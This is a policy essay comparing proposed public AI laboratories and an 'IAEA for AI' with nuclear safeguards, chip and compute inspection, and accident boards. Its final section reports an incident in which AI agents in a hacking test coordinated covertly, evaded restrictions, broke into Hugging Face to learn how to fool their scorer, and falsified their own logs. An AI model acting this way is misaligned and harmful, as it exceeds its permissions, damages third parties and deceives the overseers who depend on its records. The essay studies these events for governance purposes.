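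EFAI appears to be the result of a plan that France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. Bertuzzi reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (2026) that the launch was due in late March 2026. Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026) reported that by February the organizers had decided on early research topics, such as AI agents and models of the physical world, but not on funding, location or leadership. If this is the same project, it launched about eight months late, which is a short delay compared with ITER's but a long one for AI.

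Other European programs spread their money more widely. RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science, links existing centers instead of gathering researchers in one place. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* reports that the core of RAISE is €107 million in research grants. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition to fund one project that will train a frontier model. In Germany, the innovation agency SPRIND (2026) chose ten teams from five countries to compete for €125 million. Each team can win up to €26.5 million, so at most four can get the full amount. A competition reduces the risk of backing the wrong laboratory, but it leaves every contestant with little money.

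The most ambitious European proposal, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a CERN for AI with €35 billion over three years and trustworthy AI as its core mission. The laboratory's researchers would pursue several approaches at once, because nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI reliable. No government has committed close to €35 billion to a single laboratory.

### What the money would buy

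One can check whether €35 billion is sensible. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that a laboratory able to compete with leading companies by 2026 would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips". Each contains two AI processors, for a total of about 400,000.

The EU's planned AI "gigafactories" give a rough price. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reported that the Commission was offering €10 billion for seven data centers and hoped to attract €20 billion more from private investors. Each center would have at least 100,000 advanced chips:

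- €30 billion ÷ 700,000 chips = about €43,000 per chip, including the buildings and equipment around it.
- 400,000 chips × €43,000 = about €17 billion.

That would leave €18 billion of CFG's budget for electricity, staff, data and newer chips, so the budget is about right for the hardware the proposal describes. The price is approximate because the centers may hold more chips than the minimum and the private money may not arrive. Stan (2026) noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed in July.

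EFAI is far smaller. If its €1 billion also covers five years, it can spend €200 million a year. At the gigafactory price, the whole billion would buy about 23,000 chips and leave nothing for salaries. EFAI will get public computing time too, so it doesn't have to buy every chip it uses, but Europe's public machines are small by the standards of leading companies. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one in Finland, funded by the EU's supercomputing program and six countries. It costs almost as much as EFAI would spend in two years.

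| Project | Budget | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EFAI | About €1 billion, assuming five years | €0.2 billion |
| CERN | About 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year | €1.3 billion |
| CFG's proposed CERN for AI | €35 billion over three years | €11.7 billion |
| Stargate, the data center plan that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025 | $500 billion over four years | About €110 billion |

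Stargate is an imperfect comparison, because its data centers will also serve paying customers and companies don't always build what they announce. But EFAI is still far behind when the comparison is limited to research computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of released models. EFAI's yearly budget is less than a twentieth of that, and it starts work three years later.

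The gap will also grow if public budgets stay flat. According to CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, the cost of developing a frontier model multiplies by 3.5 each year. At that rate, a laboratory with just enough money to develop one in its first year would need about 150 times as much by its fifth. Growth that fast may not last, but even if costs only doubled each year, the original budget would cover just a sixteenth of a frontier model by then. CERN can plan an accelerator decades ahead on a steady income, but a public AI laboratory would need governments to agree on a much larger budget almost every year to stay at the frontier.

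EFAI could still be worthwhile if it found a better way to build AI that didn't depend on scale. CFG argued, about the earlier Franco-German plan, that a non-profit can take risks on new methods that companies under commercial pressure avoid. But EFAI would then be a research institute with a small chance of a breakthrough, and governments shouldn't count on it to supply frontier models to the public.

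### Researchers and access

Safety research is cheaper, but a public laboratory would have to recruit from a small group of experts. Ho and colleagues worry that it could draw them away from AI companies, where they can see how engineers build a model and catch mistakes early. They suggest joint appointments, which would keep some expertise inside the companies, though a researcher who gets half their salary from a company may be reluctant to criticize it. The companies would lose less expertise if the laboratory mostly hired university researchers and people from other fields, who currently can't get enough computing power to work on large models.

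Access to companies' models is probably the bigger obstacle. Companies fear that outside researchers could copy the weights, imitate a model by collecting its answers, or learn how to build their own. Ho and colleagues reply that the access researchers need depends on their work. Researchers can often test a model for dangerous abilities by sending it questions, as a customer would. Those who study its internal workings need the weights, but can usually work with an older, less sensitive model.

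This answer covers a lot of useful research, but problems may first appear in the newest models, which companies guard most closely. A voluntary agreement is also weakest when a finding might delay a release, because the company can stop cooperating. The laboratory could avoid depending on companies by training its own frontier models, but it would need a budget closer to the one CFG proposes.

### Dangerous models and concentrated power

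A laboratory that shares powerful AI with many countries may also spread the means to attack them. Ho and colleagues suggest strict limits on moving the model's weights. They also suggest excluding governments likely to use the technology for war, or requiring members to accept rules on AI before they get access. The laboratory could instead keep the weights in one place and let members use the model over the internet. That would make theft harder, but the host country could cut off the other members, and many governments hope to escape that kind of dependence.

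The Atomic Development Authority would have dealt with this by distributing its plants. Distributing copies of an AI model creates another danger, because each copy gives thieves another target. The choice would be hardest for MAGIC, since whoever controlled a single secure site could control the world's most powerful AI, while using many sites would make the secret harder to keep. Defenders of a joint project can fairly reply that a few companies already hold a great deal of this power, and that governments would at least have votes in an international body. But people can currently turn to a competitor when one company abuses its position. MAGIC would remove that option, so its voting rules would matter far more than CERN's. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis give few details of how governments would share control.

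A public laboratory could also add another competitor to a race that already rewards haste. European governments are open about wanting to compete. According to Science|Business, an official told a conference that RAISE aimed to outpace the United States and China. Ho and colleagues raise a more hopeful possibility, that a capable and neutral group of countries could make the race less dangerous. Governments that could rely on the group's technology would be less afraid of falling behind the leader.

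The laboratory's effect on the race depends on its size and on who joins. EFAI is too small to make OpenAI or its Chinese rivals hurry. Belfield's allied project would be large enough, and China would face a stronger rival until the agreements with adversaries were signed. MAGIC would end the race if every capable country joined and kept its promise, but if one held out, the members would have to race again or let it take the lead. Safety research adds least to the pressure to race because competitors can all use the results, although techniques that make a model more reliable can also make it easier to sell.

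## What powers does an inspecting body need to tell whether rules are kept?

A ban on rival AI projects does little if nobody can find out who is breaking it. Finding out is the job of an inspector, which Stix calls an investigator. Stix expects an inspector's findings to matter much more if it has a legal right to internal documents. An inspector that relies on voluntary cooperation will usually learn most from those with the least to hide. Stix also points out a tension between independence and access, because an inspector must keep its distance from the people whose up-to-date records it needs.

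An inspector with full access may still be unable to punish anyone. The EU gave both powers to the European Commission, which can demand a company's documents through its AI Office and can fine the company. In nuclear inspection, the IAEA's inspectors report their findings, a board of governments judges them, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. Each country starts by declaring how much material it has and where. It also sends the IAEA the designs of its nuclear facilities, so that inspectors know where material should enter, move and leave.

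Operators then keep accounts for each facility, much as a bank does for cash. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60 and ships out 50. It should have 110 kilograms left. If inspectors find 107, the 3-kilogram difference is called "material unaccounted for", and it could be due to theft, a leak into the waste or an inaccurate scale.

Inspectors check the accounts by counting fuel rods, weighing containers and taking samples for laboratories to analyze. The IAEA lists ways a country might fool them, such as falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant for the inspection. Seals and cameras make these tricks harder between visits. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Countries with almost no nuclear material follow a simpler procedure,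 so inspectors can concentrate on countries with more.

When something looks wrong, the IAEA's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member governments. The board can ask for an explanation, vote that the country has broken its agreement, and report the country to the Security Council. In June 2025, the board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, and it adopted another resolution on Iran a year later (IAEA, 2026). Technical staff provide the evidence, but governments decide whether it shows a breach. This gives the finding political weight, but it also lets governments friendly to the accused country vote against it.

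### Eight kilograms and one month

No inspector can account for every gram, so the IAEA has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it must notice. Its unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6, and the IAEA's figure allows for losses in manufacturing.

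The time limit depends on how long a country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's standard goals are as follows:

| Material | One significant quantity | Time needed to make the parts | How often inspectors should check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | Every month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | Every month |
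| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Every three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | Every year |

Spent fuel needs fewer visits because it is intensely radioactive and a country would first have to separate the plutonium chemically. The goals are also a compromise with cost. A country that already had plutonium metal could turn it into finished weapon parts in ten days, less than the month between inspections.

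Accurate measurement is hardest at plants that handle nuclear material in bulk. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan reported that its smaller Tokai plant had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than calculated. Most of the gap probably came from waste, radioactive decay and poor estimates, but the accounts alone could not rule out theft. Inspectors at such plants therefore depend heavily on cameras, seals and instruments of their own.

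### What happens when a country hides or refuses

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA discovered the scale of this program only after Iraq lost the war and the Security Council gave inspectors broad rights to search the country.

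The inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. In 1993 the IAEA began a program to fix this, and in 1997 its members agreed on the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. Countries that sign it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared parts of a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and take dust and soil samples that may reveal secret work.

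The extra access lets inspectors conclude much more, but nearly three decades after the reform they still can't rule out secret programs in most countries. In 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 countries that had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. For countries without the protocol, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. In June 2026 the EU told the board that the number was still 75, with evaluations unfinished for 63 others.

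In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors caught the problem early. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In 1993 the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council, which only urged it to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze the program for several years. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

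The IAEA's methods can detect a lie about tiny amounts of nuclear material, but a government can still leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice and keep what it has. A country that left an AI agreement could likewise keep its chips and models. But chips become outdated within a few years, so the other members could put pressure on it by refusing to sell it new ones.

Inspections also depend on physical safety. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of that month (IAEA 2026). Some inspections later resumed, but the agency stopped them all when war broke out again in February 2026. By June it had made only one routine visit, to the Bushehr power plant, and had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the material at the bombed sites. The unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits had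 ended, and inspectors would have to rebuild it. The unverified material includes 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). At about 60 percent enrichment, this uranium contains roughly ten significant quantities. In September the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, offered to send inspectors back as soon as Iran asked (Sputnik's *IAEA Ready to Immediately Deploy Inspectors to Iran If Requested* (2026)).

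*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a proposal in which rival powers would deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to attack AI infrastructure. Such an attack could leave inspectors unable to tell what remained.

### Chemical weapons have inspectors, biological weapons don't

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that inspectors can work inside private industry. In 2023, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) finished verifying the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. It also inspects ordinary factories. Phosgene was a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics, so a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year has to declare it. During a visit, companies can cover equipment or documents that would reveal trade secrets, provided they find another way to answer the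 inspectors' questions.

Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country. The OPCW's executive council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote. On paper this is among the strongest inspection powers in any treaty, but no country has ever used it. Governments probably fear that finding nothing would embarrass them, or that the accused country would demand an inspection in return.

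Routine inspection can miss violations, as Syria's case shows. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a program that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the program's scale from defectors. Countries negotiated an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The United States argued that the system would fail to catch cheats and would expose secrets about biological defense and the drug industry.

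Biology is hard to inspect partly because the amount of material a laboratory holds reveals little. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines, so nobody could define a threshold amount like the 8 kilograms used for plutonium. Quantity is a useful measure for inspecting some parts of AI but not others.

### What would AI inspectors count?

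The IAEA plans inspections by working out the ways a country could get one significant quantity of nuclear material. To train a frontier model, a country or company needs advanced chips, a data center to hold them, and a training run that uses them for weeks or months. Inspectors could try to check any of these, or the model weights that result.

| Object | What inspectors could count | What a cheat could hide | What looks feasible |
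| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Production, sales and serial numbers | Smuggled chips, or chips from an undeclared factory | A register with random checks |
| Data centers | Sites, power use and installed chips | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Finding the largest sites |
| Training runs | Computing operations and records of training | Undeclared runs, or runs split among sites | Checks on declared runs, after more research |
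| Model weights | Little beyond declared copies | Stolen or secret copies | Confirming that a model is the one testers examined |

Chips are the closest match to nuclear material because few companies can make the best ones. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each type of specialized nuclear equipment under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip an identity number, recording each change of owner, and checking the records with random audits.

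Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a data center should have 100,000 chips but has secretly sent 1,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who checks for 300 chips at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The operator could still borrow chips from another site to hide the gap, as with plutonium, so inspectors might have to visit several sites on the same day.

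A chip register covers only the chips entered in it. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect than uranium. Inspectors could help verify a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal from a trusted computer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometers away. This would help with registered chips, but a smuggler could keep a chip offline. A register would also need inspectors inside Chinese chip factories, and China would have to let them in.

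Large data centers are easier to find. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model, needs about 150 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city. Satellite images can show the buildings and cooling equipment, and power companies keep records. A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 15 megawatts and looks much like any other data center or factory. Finding a site also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing.

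### A significant quantity of computing

Inspectors would therefore need to know how much computing matters, and how soon they have to notice. A common threshold for extra scrutiny, Belfield notes, is a training run of 10²⁶ computing operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in a real training run it might achieve 40 percent of that. The "significant quantity" in chip-days is then:

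- 10²⁶ operations ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work by one chip.
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 2.9 million chip-days.

A site with 20,000 chips would need about five months for such a run, so inspectors who came every three months could catch it before it finished. A site with 100,000 chips would need only 29 days, so inspectors would have to visit at least monthly or monitor the site permanently. The 140,000 smuggled chips in Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate could finish the run in three weeks if they were all H100s in one place.

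Inspectors could then account for computing as they do for plutonium. They would multiply the number of chips by the days in the period, subtract the declared uses, and ask about whatever remained. As at Rokkasho, a small percentage error could hide a large amount. A site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, so an 8 percent error would be enough to hide a complete run.

AI inspectors also face a problem that nuclear inspectors don't. A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did decades ago, but AI researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take an eighth as many two years later, and a site with only 10,000 chips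 could train it in about five weeks. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger would have to fall regularly, bringing more sites under inspection each time, while one meant to track only the frontier could rise.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by having the company save copies of the model during training, then rerunning randomly chosen stretches to see whether the results match. If 5 percent of the record were false, 60 random checks would expose it about 95 percent of the time. But this works only for declared runs, and the inspections in Iraq before 1991 had the same limit. Belfield describes a way to look for undeclared runs, in which auditors send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditors learn nothing about its other work.

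A company could also split a training run among many small sites. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters, small by frontier standards, on machines spread over three continents. Some newer training methods also have a model attempt tasks repeatedly and learn from its successes. Much of that work looks the same to an outside monitor as serving customers.

Model weights are the part of AI most like bacteria, because one copy is enough to make as many more as anyone wants. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fits on a portable one-terabyte drive. Inspectors can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights to confirm that a company has released the same model that testers examined. The fingerprint is of little use against theft, because a thief can change it by changing one number in the weights. The best protection is to stop copies from leaving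 the company, but in 2024 Belfield reported that no AI company's security was good enough to reliably stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees, let alone foreign governments. Once a company publishes its weights, inspectors can control only the chips that run them.

### What the research finds feasible

Two large studies from 2025 give cautious grounds for optimism about checking whether the biggest AI projects follow rules. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identify six largely independent ways to check. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. A government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. Baker and colleagues add that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested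 against serious attempts to break it.

Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues similarly conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, though verifying some would require large investments in new equipment. Both studies analyze designs that no government has tried on a rival determined to cheat.

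Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than counting. A company won't let foreign inspectors read its training data or copy its weights, but the inspectors can't trust results from a computer that the company controls. One solution is a sealed computer that both sides have examined, which runs the check and reveals only whether the model passed. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the same problem for nuclear weapons from 1996 to 2002, developing instruments that could confirm a container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. The governments never put the system into use, so it is evidence that engineers can design such a check, but not that rivals will accept it.

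Inspection methods that rely on people deserve more attention than they usually get. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons program, and an Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz enrichment plant in 2002. A secret frontier AI project would need hundreds of skilled staff, some of whom might reveal it. Besides access to documents and machines, an inspecting body would therefore benefit from the right to interview employees in private and from laws that protect them afterward.

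### The debate over an "IAEA for AI"

The idea became prominent in May 2023, when three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They expected the world to need something like the IAEA for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. This body would inspect systems, require audits, test whether projects met safety standards and restrict how companies used or secured their models. The next month António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he was open to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but pointed out that only member states could create it.

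Guterres has since emphasized agreeing on rules more than creating an agency. In November 2026 he asked governments for a framework within a year, and suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He told the Security Council that the framework should have independent oversight and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account.

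Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga to succeed him, used the nuclear comparison more directly in a September interview with the news agency AFP. Digital Journal covered it under the headline *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she warned that a third world war would involve AI as well as nuclear weapons, and argued that the United States and China had to reach an agreement. She called for urgency and cooperation, but did not propose an inspection body or explain what it would inspect.

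Grossi, who runs the IAEA and whom Argentina nominated for the same UN post, doubted that anyone could oversee everything happening in Russia, China and the United States as if it were one thing. In the interview, which RIA Novosti published in July as *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he preferred to set common criteria and work with the leading companies to get some minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, went further in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He considers a comprehensive ban practically impossible to verify, because advanced work is secret, AI has a huge number of users, and companies can build it into almost anything.

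Kozyulin is right about a comprehensive ban, but his objection is much weaker against a rule that covers only the largest training runs. If a dangerous run takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, inspectors don't need to attempt the impossible task of checking every laptop. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works by the political scientist Sophia Hatz, finds the same shift in the literature, from inspecting software to controlling hardware. In a 2023 study covered by the review, Baker argues that checking compliance with AI agreements could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear ones if governments prepare the methods in advance.

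International bodies already inspect private companies. The OPCW inspects private chemical plants, and companies own many of the reactors under IAEA safeguards. This weakens the objection that AI can't be inspected in the same way because private companies lead its development. Inspections do require national laws that let a government order its companies to admit inspectors.

The pace of AI is a more serious problem. The IAEA took six years to get from the discoveries in Iraq to the Additional Protocol, and several generations of AI models would appear in that time. An AI inspector would need the power to adjust its own thresholds and methods, within limits set by its founding treaty.

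The strongest objection is political. According to the review, governments don't agree about the risks of AI as they did about the risks of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Even in the nuclear case, shared fear alone was not enough. According to one study in the review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI.

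Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts for discussing stability between rivals, helps identify approaches that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. None of this requires an AI agency to look like the IAEA, and Hatz reports that many researchers think copying any single existing institution would be wrong.

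The IAEA's exemptions would be especially bad to copy. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to open to inspectors, and can withdraw material from safeguards. Countries without nuclear weapons can also withdraw material for some military uses, such as powering submarines. An AI agency on these terms would inspect countries with a few data centers while the United States and China exempted their most worrying projects.

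The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a better precedent for inspecting the leaders. The two superpowers gave up a whole class of missiles, and each let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile factories for 13 years. American inspectors were stationed at Votkinsk, in Russia, because the factory there made a permitted missile with a stage that closely resembled one from a banned missile. They stayed outside the plant and checked what came out of the gate, using equipment that could scan the inside of large containers. Inspectors at the gate of a data center could similarly count the chips that enter and leave without seeing any company's code, but they would need some of the newer methods to learn what the chips were doing inside.

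## Who finds out why an AI system caused harm?

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a routine test of how well its models could hack. During the test, AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An inspector who counted the chips in OpenAI's data centers that month would probably have found nothing wrong.

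An accident investigator would look for the causes and recommend changes, leaving courts and regulators to decide who is guilty and who pays. ICAO's rules on air crashes make prevention the sole purpose of an investigation because a mechanic who fears prosecution will say as little as possible. Investigators also have to keep looking once they have found the person who made a mistake, because another mechanic may make the same one.

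### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It has about 400 employees and is independent of the Department of Transportation. After a crash, its investigators take charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders, interview witnesses and subpoena records.

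Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can't know every aircraft as well as its manufacturer does, so the NTSB brings in the organizations involved as "parties". The airline, the manufacturer, the pilots' union and the aviation regulator send engineers and pilots, but not lawyers or insurers. The parties see evidence as it comes in and can propose conclusions, but the NTSB's staff write the report and its board members vote on the probable cause.

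A party that breaks the rules can lose access to the evidence. In 2024 a Boeing executive gave journalists unpublished details about the investigation of a panel that had blown out of a 737 in flight. The NTSB stopped sharing its evidence with Boeing but kept the power to subpoena the company's records.

Federal law bars anyone from using the NTSB's report in a lawsuit for damages. Lawyers can use the facts investigators gathered, but they have to prove the cause of the crash themselves, so companies risk less by helping investigators.

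The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. The Department of Transportation has 90 days to answer each recommendation it receives and must explain any refusal. By the NTSB's own count, it has made more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and recipients have adopted more than 80 percent of them, though some only after very long delays. In 1970, the NTSB first called for technology that automatically stops trains before a collision. Congress required it in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railroads finished installing it in 2020.

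The board can also argue for its recommendations in public. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board's final report made 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). In February 2026 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, criticized a House bill on aviation safety for falling short of those recommendations (AM 590 The Answer, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'*). A month later the board thanked House leaders for accepting its help in revising the bill. The revised version would require the aviation regulator and two departments to act.

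### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI traced the incident back to May, when agents in training found that they could leave each other notes in an internal service for installing software. On 27 June a security alert led staff to discover agents doing this during a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service and responded by shutting it down. It added restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents soon found ways around the restrictions, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

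Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. It had already reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July.

After the incident, Hugging Face analyzed its own records and found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI investigated itself and had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check its main findings. California's attorney general also announced an investigation, but an attorney general looks for violations of the law.

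Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, carried out the closest thing to an independent accident investigation, at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test.

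This investigation changed the explanation of the attack. Early accounts, such as *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), said the agents broke in to get the test answers. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it into passing them on impossible tasks. If that's right, fixing the impossible tasks might have removed the motive, but hiding the answers better would not have.

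### What evidence an investigator needs

METR had published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed on terms with OpenAI. It wanted outsiders to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It got only part of this:

| Evidence | What it can show | What METR and Redwood had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs | What happened, and in what order | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
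| The exact model version | Whether it would do the same again, and under what conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model that drove the attack |
| Training records | How the model came to behave this way | Outside the agreed scope |
| Staff interviews | What people knew and why they acted as they did | Nine researchers, about the agents and the data; the company's safeguards and response were outside the scope |

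OpenAI was generous within those limits. It first gave the three investigators about 285 transcripts it had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger set. The investigators spent six days on site in total.

But the terms left out some of the most important questions, including why staff let the test continue on 27 June, which the NTSB would have wanted to know. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although METR said that nothing important was removed without a note in the text. METR also said that some of its judgment calls were affected by trying not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The NTSB doesn't have this concern, because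 airlines can't refuse an investigation.

The logs were also unreliable because agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small experiments. An AI company would need to store logs where agents can't reach them and keep them long enough for investigators to retrieve them. In the Boeing case, the cockpit voice recorder had recorded over the accident before anyone saved the audio.

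Three people couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but could not rule this out. A permanent accident board could use a model from another company, or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Can an analyzer do an investigator's job?

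The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had to work from other people's accounts of the incident when it wrote its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief relies on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The panel said the simplest lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It warned that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. The panel did not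 estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it presented practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, not recommendations.

The panel can't do an investigator's job because it has no right to demand evidence. METR did not check OpenAI's own report, so most of what the panel knows about the events of May and June comes from OpenAI. Any question that OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation was therefore hard for the panel to answer too.

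Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of the model. They argue that the agents did what one would expect from systems with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak restrictions. They would rather rely on corporate liability, which doesn't depend on contested predictions of catastrophe. The criticism is partly unfair, because the panel's brief does say that agents' behavior follows from companies' choices. The brief does write more about agents than about managers, but this may be partly because the best independent evidence was almost entirely about the agents.

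Liability wouldn't replace an investigation, since a court has to know what caused the harm before it can decide who should pay. An analyzer's strength is comparing cases. The panel notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 cases of AI agents acting against their users' intentions by May 2026.

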